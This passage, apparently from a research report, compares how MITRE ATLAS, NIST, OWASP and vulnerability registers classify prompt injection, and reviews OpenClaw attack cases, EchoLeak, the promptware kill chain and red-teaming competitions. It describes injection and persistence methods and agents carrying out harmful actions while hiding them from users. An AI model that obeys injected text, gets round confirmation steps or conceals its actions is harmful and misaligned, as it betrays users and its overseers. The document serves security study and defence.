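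On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic. Some model files contain the template that assembles the prompt, including the markers that separate the developer's text from the user's. The attacker alters this template before the victim downloads the file. Every prompt can then include a hidden instruction, although the weights are unchanged. This technique is harder to classify because MITRE lists it as a way of manipulating a model, but its effect is prompt injection. The application itself inserts the attacker's instruction when it builds the prompt.

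### The three attacks compared

The table uses the July 2026 release of the catalogue. MITRE has renamed the third technique from Poison Training Data to Training Data Poisoning. The mitigations listed are only examples.

| | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry created | October 2023 | May 2021 | May 2021 |
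| What the attacker controls | Text or other media that enters the prompt | The input that the model has to judge | Training examples, their labels, or feedback from users |
| Stage | Use | Use | Training |
| ATLAS tactics | Execution | Initial Access, Defense Evasion, Impact | Persistence |
| Effect | The model follows the attacker's instructions | The model misjudges the input | The trained model makes errors or contains a backdoor |
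| Systems | Generative and agentic | Predictive | Predictive, generative and agentic |
| Maturity | Realized (direct), Demonstrated (indirect and triggered) | Realized | Realized |
| Mitigations | Filters, instructions to the model, safety training, access controls, logging, limits on tools | Hardened models, groups of different models, cleaning or screening of inputs | Cleaning of training data, records of its origin, an inventory of components |

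Evasion appears under three tactics because its purpose depends on which model is fooled. Fooling a face-recognition check can get an attacker into a system, while fooling a malware detector hides an attack already under way. Prompt injection could appear under many more tactics, since an attacker can tell an agent to do anything its tools allow. MITRE avoids this by listing prompt injection once and giving the resulting actions their own entries.

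The doctored CV shows why the system column matters. The candidate wants a wrong score, as a spammer does, but MITRE restricts Evade AI Model to predictive systems. If a language model scores the CV by following hidden text, the attack belongs under prompt injection. An attacker may also use prompt injection to avoid detection. MITRE's entry on evading security analysis cites a Check Point Research report on malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI detectors.

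To harden predictive models against evasion, MITRE lists certified robustness, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Its mitigations for prompt injection include no such guarantee. The proof needs a limit on the attacker's change, like the *ε* in the formula for evasion. An injected sentence has no comparable limit, since it can be long or short and its effect depends on whether the model treats it as an instruction.

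The measures MITRE links to prompt injection vary in how much they can do:

| Mitigation | How it is meant to help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Users must identify themselves, and the company monitors their queries | An indirect attacker never logs in |
| Guidelines | The system prompt tells the model to treat outside content as untrusted | Goodside's warning to GPT-3 in 2022 failed |
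| Guardrails | Filters check prompts, retrieved documents, answers and tool requests | Aim got EchoLeak past Copilot's classifier |
| Alignment | Training makes the model less likely to follow unsafe prompts | It offers no guarantee against a new attack |
| Logging | Staff can find unsafe prompts in the records | It may reveal an attack only after the damage |
| Restricted tools | Tools stop working, or need approval, once untrusted text enters the prompt | Rehberger's delayed instruction got around a similar rule in Gemini |

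These measures are still useful despite their weaknesses, because an attacker may have to get past several at once. Unlike the first four, restricting tools can limit the damage even when the model follows the injected instructions. MITRE also recommends human approval for important actions, but warns that approvals take time and suggests keeping the strictest checks for the most consequential tasks.

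MITRE links another important defence, tight permissions for privileged agents, to later steps in an attack, such as misuse of tools and theft or destruction of data, but not to prompt injection itself. This defence agrees with David C's advice to limit what a successful injection can do. A reader who opened only the prompt injection entry, AML.T0051, would miss it, so the entry is best read with the techniques that follow it in an attack.

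MITRE's D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, also reproduces the definition of prompt injection. D3FEND works out which defences apply to a technique by linking it to the artifacts it affects, such as files or network messages. Its page on prompt injection had not yet linked the technique to any artifact.

### Four OpenClaw cases in ten days

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its owner's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Owners can extend it with add-ons called skills. In a report published on 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) analysed four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February.

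| Date | Entry point | Effect | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control panels left open to the internet | Access to stored credentials and full control inside OpenClaw's container | Only in a broad sense |
| 26 January | A skill on the public registry ClawdHub | Code ran on the user's computer | Yes |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | Control of the whole computer | No |
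| 3 February | Instructions in a web page | The agent ran a script and kept accepting the attacker's commands | Yes, indirect |

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels for the agent OpenClaw. Its configuration file contained credentials for connected applications, and the researcher could use its skills by typing requests into the chat window. MITRE lists direct prompt injection among the common techniques in its investigation, and this case fits its broad definition, although the researcher didn't have to disguise an instruction as data. The panel let anyone in, and OpenClaw obeyed the researcher as it would have obeyed its owner, so a password would have helped more than a model better at recognising injections.

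In the second case, researchers demonstrated an attack by hiding a malicious prompt inside a skill. They also exploited weaknesses in an API, an interface between programs, to make the skill seem trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Because the researchers were manipulating signs of trust, the download figure is not evidence that 4,000 computers were compromised. The case combines prompt injection with a supply-chain attack, in which the victim installs something harmful from a source they trust.

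The third case relied on an ordinary software flaw, CVE-2026-25253. As with AgentForger, the attack involved cross-site request forgery and began with a click on a link. The attacker could then change OpenClaw's settings, turn off requests for confirmation and escape the sandbox. The attack did not require the model to treat data as an instruction, and a developer can fix such a flaw in the software around the model.

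Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated the fourth attack, which shows most clearly how ATLAS tactics combine. Text on a web page imitated the control markers that OpenClaw uses, and the model called a tool that ran a script. The script added malicious instructions to future system prompts, and the attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. These steps correspond to the ATLAS tactics Execution, Persistence, and Command and Control. Greshake and colleagues had shown a similar sequence in 2023, but in an application they had built for the purpose.

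The cases had different causes, but MITRE found recurring weaknesses in OpenClaw's design. The agent stored web pages, its owner's commands and the output of skills in the same memory, with no expiry date and no record of which to trust. The same agent also read untrusted material and carried out powerful actions. A false note could therefore influence the agent's actions long after the web page it came from was gone.

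### Seven new techniques and fourteen labels

MITRE reported that the investigation had revealed seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". The report's table contains fourteen and does not mark the seven. Several of the fourteen were already in the catalogue, including prompt injection itself. The table gives each technique a maturity label:

| Tactic | Techniques | Label, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
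| Initial Access | Prompt smuggling through a public application; drive-by compromise | Demonstrated |
| Initial Access | Supply-chain compromise through software; through a model | Realized |
| Execution | Malicious link; prompt injection in all three forms | Demonstrated |
| Persistence | Poisoning of an agent's memory or thread | Demonstrated |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to the host computer | Demonstrated |
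| Defense Evasion | Changes to an agent's configuration | Demonstrated |
| Credential Access | Credentials taken through tools; from the configuration | Demonstrated |
| Collection | Data taken from AI services | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration | Data sent out through an agent's tools | Realized |
| Impact | Data destroyed through an agent's tools | Demonstrated |

According to the creation dates in the July data, MITRE created four of the new techniques on 30 January, in the middle of the OpenClaw cases: Escape to Host, Exploitation for Credential Access, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, and the use of an AI agent for command and control. It labels all four Demonstrated. Vectra AI names a fifth addition from February, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. MITRE's July release covers this technique in a broader entry on poisoned models, data and tools.

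"New" here means new to ATLAS. MITRE links the first three of those entries to counterparts in ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, so security staff had dealt with such methods before. "Unique to OpenClaw" is also hard to reconcile with the report's next sentence, that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. The investigation is more convincing as evidence that agents give attackers additional ways to use known methods against companies.

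The report lists mitigations as still under investigation for three techniques: the malicious link, escape to the host, and changes to the agent's configuration. The attacker in the case of 1 February used all three, and MITRE had identified the attacker's steps within days.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team mapped the attacks to find the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a step that many attacks share is sensible, but four cases cannot show which techniques are most likely in general, especially when researchers chose what to look for and what to publish. The report also uses maturity to judge likelihood, although a well-documented technique may be rare.

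Sundar calls the cases "incidents", a word ATLAS uses more narrowly. The report calls the one-click attack an exercise, and PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, lists HiddenLayer's attack as one too. The skill was a proof of concept. None of the four summaries describes a criminal stealing from an OpenClaw user.

### How far the catalogue can serve as evidence

MITRE bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. Most of the first thirteen cases were demonstrations. These are valuable because they can reveal a flaw before it harms anyone, but they cannot show how many attackers have found the same flaw, so counting the case studies would not give a rate of attack.

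The selection also depends on who contributes. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new procedures that make it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies. Between 2024 and April 2026, a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Submission is voluntary. A security firm gains attention from a clever demonstration, while a company that has lost customer data may prefer not to report the attack, or may not know about it.

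In the July 2026 data, MITRE labels prompt injection as a whole and its direct form Realized, but labels the indirect form only Demonstrated. Anyone who filters the catalogue for realized techniques will find prompt injection, but may not notice that the label does not cover the indirect form, which most threatens email assistants and agents. People have placed instructions for chatbots on live web pages since 2023, but finding such text does not by itself prove that an attack succeeded.

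A Realized label on a later step of an attack does not prove that a prompt injection caused that step. MITRE labels the theft of data through an agent's tools Realized, but one relevant real case, which it cites under tool poisoning, was a backdoor in an email tool. In such an attack the harmful behaviour is in the tool's own code, so the model does not have to follow any malicious instruction. MITRE labels this form of tool poisoning Realized. It labels the form that hides instructions in a tool's description Demonstrated, and the form that returns them in the tool's results only Feasible. These last two forms work much like prompt injection, and the evidence for them is weaker.

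Some labels seem too low even by MITRE's own definitions. MITRE rates Extract LLM System Prompt as Feasible, the level for research settings. But Twitter users got the remote-work bot to reveal its instructions in 2022, and Microsoft confirmed the rules that Liu extracted from Bing Chat the following year. Both were working products, so at least Demonstrated seems justified. A low label can mean either that nobody has carried out the attack or that MITRE has not updated the entry.

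The catalogue also changes quickly. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter.

| Release | Published counts |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations, 33 case studies |
| May 2026 | 16 tactics, 101 techniques |
| July 2026 | 16 tactics, 37 mitigations |

The May figures come from *mitre atlas*, an outside copy of that release. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques to 101 in eight months, but some of the additions, such as OS Credential Dumping and Process Discovery, are long-established methods that attackers can also use around AI systems. The increase is therefore not a count of newly invented methods. Between the OpenClaw report and the July release, the label for destroying data through an agent's tools changed from Demonstrated to Realized, so a company that cites an ATLAS label should also give the release.

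### What ATT&CK added

ATLAS is meant to complement ATT&CK, which far more security teams already use. In the July 2026 ATLAS data, MITRE lists ATT&CK counterparts for phishing and many other techniques but none for LLM Prompt Injection, so teams working only from ATT&CK had no matching entry to consult.

Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the part that covers company networks, which now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The overview does not mention prompt injection, so the announcement alone does not show that ATT&CK has adopted it as a technique. The only AI example it names is a campaign, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A catalogue can expand its coverage of attackers who use AI to help break into networks without covering those who give false instructions to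 someone else's AI.

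## How NIST, OWASP and vulnerability databases classify prompt injection

MITRE sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage. NIST sorts them by which property of the system they violate, so one attack can appear under several headings. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, ranks risks mainly by how seriously practitioners take them. Two public registers, CVE and CWE, cover flaws in software products.

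### Four goals in the NIST taxonomy

NIST's current taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker may have:

- Availability breakdown: preventing other people from using the system reliably.
- Integrity violation: making the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise: obtaining restricted information, such as training data or documents that the application can read.
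- Misuse enablement: getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

Misuse enablement applies only to generative AI. The other goals are the traditional concerns of computer security.

The 2025 edition also introduced an index that gives each attack a number. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a slide presentation, explained that precise references would help companies build products that check compliance. The index places the main attacks as follows:

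| Attack | Type of AI | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Predictive | Integrity |
| Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Predictive | Availability |
| Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Generative | Availability, integrity |
| Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) | Generative | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Generative | Availability, integrity, privacy |

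Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits how an application joins untrusted text to a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the developer. Direct injection requires only query access, the ability to send requests to the model. Indirect injection requires resource control, the ability to change outside material that the model will read while it is running.

The number NISTAML.018 covers more than its name in the index suggests. In the body of the taxonomy, it labels the section on direct prompting attacks, which include every attack the system's main user makes through prompts, including jailbreaks.

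Indirect injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy because the attacker can choose the model's task. Hidden text can make a system less available by giving the model a long, pointless task to finish before it answers, or by telling it not to use its search tool. It can violate integrity by making the model produce a false summary, suppress a source or switch to another task while acting as an agent. It can compromise privacy by making an email assistant forward messages to the attacker. By these definitions, the doctored CV is an integrity violation and the theft of a key through Slack AI is a privacy compromise.

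The index entry for indirect injection does not list misuse, presumably because the person who wants forbidden output is usually the one typing the prompt, while a stranger who plants text on a web page may never see the reply. But the taxonomy is not consistent. Vassilev and colleagues include jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, and their diagram of attacks on generative AI appears to place indirect injection under misuse as well. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for their report has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, which NIST plans to correct in a later revision. Some of the index numbers will probably change, which would affect software built around them.

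NIST lists evasion only under predictive AI because it defines evasion as changing a model's prediction. Poisoning appears under both predictive and generative AI because both have a training stage. Generative models are especially exposed to poisoning because developers collect their training text from a vast number of websites. An attacker may be able to buy the domain name of a site that a training set points to and replace its content.

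What counts as evasion is partly a choice of classification. Some attackers use a program to search for a string of characters that makes a chatbot comply with a forbidden request. Vassilev and colleagues note that this resembles the optimisation used in evasion, but they classify it as direct prompting. NIST's announcement of the taxonomy lists evasion among the attacks on generative AI too.

### OWASP's Top 10 and what it rests on

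OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The next edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024, and the 2026 edition followed in August 2026. Prompt injection, which OWASP numbers LLM01, has ranked first in all three.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes LLM01 as input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition is much broader than NIST's because it does not require untrusted text to be joined to a trusted prompt. It also does not require an attacker, since a clumsily worded question could change a chatbot's behaviour by accident. The security company Invicti (2026) reports that the latest edition expanded the entry to cover injections that cross from one medium to another,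 persist in memory or spread their damage through agents.

Perez and Ribeiro studied prompt leaking in 2022 as a goal of prompt injection. OWASP gave it a separate entry, "system prompt leakage", in the 2025 edition of its list. According to Real Python, the 2026 edition renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" to cover any material in the prompt that users are not supposed to see but an attacker can read back.

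OWASP based its earlier rankings on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 it also compared their vote with recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, co-chair of the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that his team had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the vote counted for about 75 percent of the final ranking and the incidents for 25 percent.

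| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Too few incidents for a place in the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agrees closely with the vote |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 | Agrees closely with the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Among the most frequent |

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the first row: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare, and the data fit both explanations. Some categories also produce records more easily than others. A chatbot can misinform people without any attacker, and a classifier might file an injection that exposed customer data under disclosure.

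Several of the companies that support the list sell security products for AI, according to the announcement of the new edition (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). That doesn't make the vote wrong, but injection's first place reflects how much attention practitioners think it deserves, not how often attacks occur. OWASP mainly advises developers to assume that the model will eventually follow an injected instruction, and to limit what it can do and where its output can go. This advice would make sense even if attacks were rare.

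OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and technical writers worked on it, according to Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. The first entry, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), describes an outcome in which an attacker changes an agent's objectives, how it chooses tasks or how it makes decisions. LatticeFlow AI lists prompt injection as one way to do this, along with deceptive tool results, forged messages between agents and poisoned outside data. NIST would count several of these as indirect prompt injection, since they work by changing material the model reads.

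FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists memory and context poisoning as a separate entry, ASI06. An email that plants a false memory, like those Zhang and colleagues tested, could therefore go under either heading. Cycode says the list is based on real incidents from 2025 and gives EchoLeak as an example. But researchers discovered EchoLeak, and it is not known to have been used to steal data.

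### A weakness type with few entries

The CWE register describes types of mistake, so that people reporting a vulnerability can say what kind of flaw caused it. The entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", dates from November 2024 and began as a proposal by Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directives. Prompt injection is an attack that this weakness makes possible. MITRE places the entry under CWE-77, command injection, the term Cefalu used for the behaviour in the first report to OpenAI.

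MITRE gives the example of a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies the two identifiers, and the program inserts them into a prewritten question. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second identifier, and the chatbot writes one. The developer can prevent this by accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits. This works because valid input has a narrow form. A translation service or an email assistant has to accept almost any text, so its developer can't apply a similar rule. MITRE nevertheless rates cleaning user input as highly effective in general, which is hard to reconcile with David C's view that language models are inherently confusable.

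Another of MITRE's examples is an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE suggests instructing the model to refuse requests for the token and considers the risk much lower with that instruction, although Goodside's warning to GPT-3 had failed. MITRE also suggests designing the application so that the prompt contains no secrets, which is safer.

Few vulnerabilities carry the CWE-1427 label. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 19. The most recent, from August 2026, was in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where an injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before the agent runs a command. The page also listed CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). Some of the labels look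 wrong. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* listed 17 vulnerabilities, including one that lets an attacker swap a file that Johnson Controls software loads, which seems unrelated to language models.

Many prompt injections never receive a CVE number, probably in part because the CVE list records flaws in particular products, whereas the tendency to follow instructions in data is common to language models. To report a distinct vulnerability, a researcher usually has to find something more specific, such as a missing consent check or the gaps in Copilot's safeguards.

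Suppliers issue many of the CVE numbers for their own products, and they may not agree that a flaw exists. Slack at first described the behaviour of Slack AI as intended, and OpenAI called the display of images in ChatGPT a feature. Many of the affected products are also online services, which the supplier can fix for all customers at once, so they have no update to install and less need for a number to track the flaw. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, did receive a number even though Copilot is an online service.

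An injection with a CVE number may lack the CWE-1427 label. MITRE advises that a different weakness type may be needed if the developer built prompts from untrustworthy third-party sources, as can happen in indirect injection, or if the main problem is jailbreaking. In some of MITRE's examples, an injection leads to a more familiar flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code. A search for CWE-1427 would miss a case recorded only under the familiar flaw. Because OWASP took some of its 2026 incidents from vulnerability databases, these gaps may also have lowered its count of injections.

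### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to TechFeed's summary, OWASP's 2026 list puts both direct and indirect jailbreaks under LLM01. Willison rejects this classification, and in March 2024 published an article called *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*.

OWASP's choice to cover prompt injection and jailbreaking in one entry makes most sense for a developer securing a product. In both attacks, someone supplies text that makes the model do something the developer wanted to prevent. Attackers use many of the same methods for both, including role-play, encoded text and instructions to disregard earlier rules. If a system prompt tells a chatbot not to give medical advice and a user persuades it to do so, the user has both overridden the developer's prompt and escaped a restriction, so arguing over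 which name applies would not help the developer. Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe an attacker injecting a jailbreak to override a system prompt. A single entry also makes a team less likely to test for one problem and forget the other.

Willison argues that prompt injection depends on an application combining its developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak needs only a model and a person who wants something the model's maker has forbidden.

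A model can be vulnerable to prompt injection without being vulnerable to jailbreaking, and vice versa. If perfect safety training kept a model from ever producing forbidden material, the model might still forward an inbox to a stranger whose email told it to, because forwarding email is an ordinary, permitted action. If a model never mistook data for an instruction, its user could still talk it into explaining how to make a weapon, because the user is entitled to give it instructions.

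A defence against one attack may therefore do nothing about the other, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate when choosing or testing defences. For example, a company that installs a filter for dangerous content has not secured its email assistant. OWASP's grouping does less harm in a checklist if the team tests for each attack separately. NIST's definitions are closer to Willison's, since they treat jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as overlapping kinds of direct prompting attack. But both have the same number, NISTAML.018, so anyone who uses only the index cannot tell them apart.

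### Promptware and its seven stages

The other dispute is about how much of an attack the term should cover. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt argued in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (14 January 2026) that attacks on language-model applications form a distinct class of malware. They called it "promptware", a word Nassi had used in print since 2024. A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, any of which a defender can try to interrupt. The chain had five steps in the paper's first version and has seven in the February version (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), where prompt injection is only the first.

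| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the prompt, for example through an email or calendar invitation (prompt injection) |
| Privilege escalation | The model gets past its safety training or the developer's restrictions (jailbreaking) |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt uses the model to find out which data and tools are available |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in the application's memory or in documents it may retrieve again |
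| Command and control | The application fetches new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, spends money, runs code or causes other harm |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026:

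| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

The paper's abstract reports "at least twenty-one" cases with four or more stages, although these figures add up to 22. No case had more than five stages. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. In one, false memories made ChatGPT keep fetching instructions from a page on GitHub.

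The main argument for the term "promptware" is that "prompt injection" sounds like a single flaw with a single fix. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls the current discussion "dangerously myopic" for this reason. If some injected text will always get through, developers also need to stop the application from fetching new instructions, protect its memory and restrict its tools. Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences and found plenty of work on the first two stages, but only three methods against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. The stages also help with comparing risks. An application with neither memory nor powerful tools is in less danger than one with both, even if the same injection works on each.

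The best argument for the older usage is that an injection involves more than getting text into the prompt. For Brodt and colleagues, initial access is complete once the attacker's text is in the prompt, before the model responds. By this definition, a malicious email that an assistant reads and ignores is a successful prompt injection. NIST and MITRE use "prompt injection" for attacks that change what the model does, as Willison did when he introduced the term. The promptware scheme also counts overriding the developer's instructions as jailbreaking, although Goodside's original examples of prompt injection did just that. Brodt and colleagues accept that some attacks don't require jailbreaking, because the injected task is one the model would normally perform.

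The stage counts also depend on some lenient criteria. A malicious message counts as persistence if it stays in an inbox where an assistant may retrieve it, so many ordinary email attacks gain a stage. Brodt and colleagues distinguish this from a stronger kind of persistence, in which a false memory enters every later conversation, but both add one stage to the total. The sample consists of prominent cases, mostly demonstrations by researchers, so the increase since 2023 may reflect new product features and what researchers chose to try as much as any change in what criminals do.

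MITRE already gives the later stages of an attack their own entries in ATLAS without narrowing the meaning of prompt injection, so defenders can track a whole attack without adopting the word "promptware". The proposal's evidence that researchers have neglected defences against those later stages is more valuable than the new term.

### EchoLeak under each scheme

EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email, can be classified under all of these schemes. The CVE number and the promptware stages come from published classifications of the case. The other rows come from applying each scheme's definitions to published accounts of the attack.

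| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), under privacy | The attacker controlled an email that Copilot read, and could obtain private data |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form (AML.T0051), followed by LLM Response Rendering | Instructions arrived in an email, and an image request carried the data out |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Prompt Injection (LLM01), leading to Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | The email changed Copilot's behaviour and exposed internal files |
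| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Copilot carried out the attacker's task |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | The flaw was in a specific product, which Microsoft could fix |
| CWE | CWE-1427, or another type if the main fault was trusting outside email | Copilot combined untrusted text with its instructions |
| Willison's distinction | Prompt injection, not a jailbreak | The attacker exploited the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and did not need forbidden content |
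| Promptware | Four stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, actions on objective | Brodt and colleagues count the email, Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved text, the email's continued availability for retrieval, and the theft |

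## What tests of models and defences have shown

Researchers estimate how likely an indirect prompt injection, such as the EchoLeak email, is to work by attacking models in simulated workplaces and counting the successes. Measured success rates range from 0 to more than 80 percent. The same model can score near either end, depending on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had and what the agent was doing.

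### From 11 to 81 percent

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a set of experiments that used AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a public test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent works with simulated tools in an office workspace, a travel service, Slack or a bank. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material the agent reads while doing it contains an injected malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

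CAISI tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11 percent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. The testers developed them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on the rest, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases.

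Both measurements used the same model. The 11 percent figure measured its resistance to already published attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to use only those. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without being adapted to them, so an attacker may not need to know the victim's environment in detail.

CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but much more often on some tasks than on others. Attempts to run a malicious script often succeeded, and such a script can allow further attacks on the user's computer. File theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email, although the two counted equally in the average.

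### 1.8 million attempts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025 the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model they faced. The 44 scenarios included a medical assistant that had to keep other patients' records private. In about 1.8 million attempts, participants got the agents to violate their policies more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly.

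The attack success rates below are percentages of user sessions in which an attack succeeded. A session can presumably include several attempts, which would explain why the overall rate is 12.7 percent even though only about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| An objective that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | none reported |
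| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The comparison is rough, because participants chose their own targets and methods, and many of the direct attacks were what Willison would call jailbreaks. But the gap was widest for prohibited actions, which owners of email assistants and coding agents have most reason to fear.

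Gray Swan's team then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one query per target, the models violated their policies on 20 to 60 percent of the targets. With ten queries, most models violated them on nearly 100 percent. Every attack in this collection had already worked against at least one model, so the figures show what someone with a good stock of attacks can do, and a beginner would do worse.

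*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little relationship between a model's capability and its vulnerability, whereas Perez and Ribeiro had concluded in 2022 that more capable models were more vulnerable. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and much more capable, but their robustness did not differ to a similar degree.

### Attacks the user does not notice

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect injection and set a stricter test for success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An injection in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as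 read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The published text gives these rates for individual models, as shares of attempts:

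| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The other eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, fell between the top and bottom rows. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Four other scenarios had served as a pilot.

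Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters. An outsider sending an email to a stranger's assistant would have none of these advantages. But the rates leave out harmful attacks that the model's reply revealed to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The 16 percent figure is often the relevant one, because when a theft takes seconds, the user may read the reply too late to stop it.

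After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, so an attacker who gets past it can often reuse the same attack on other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

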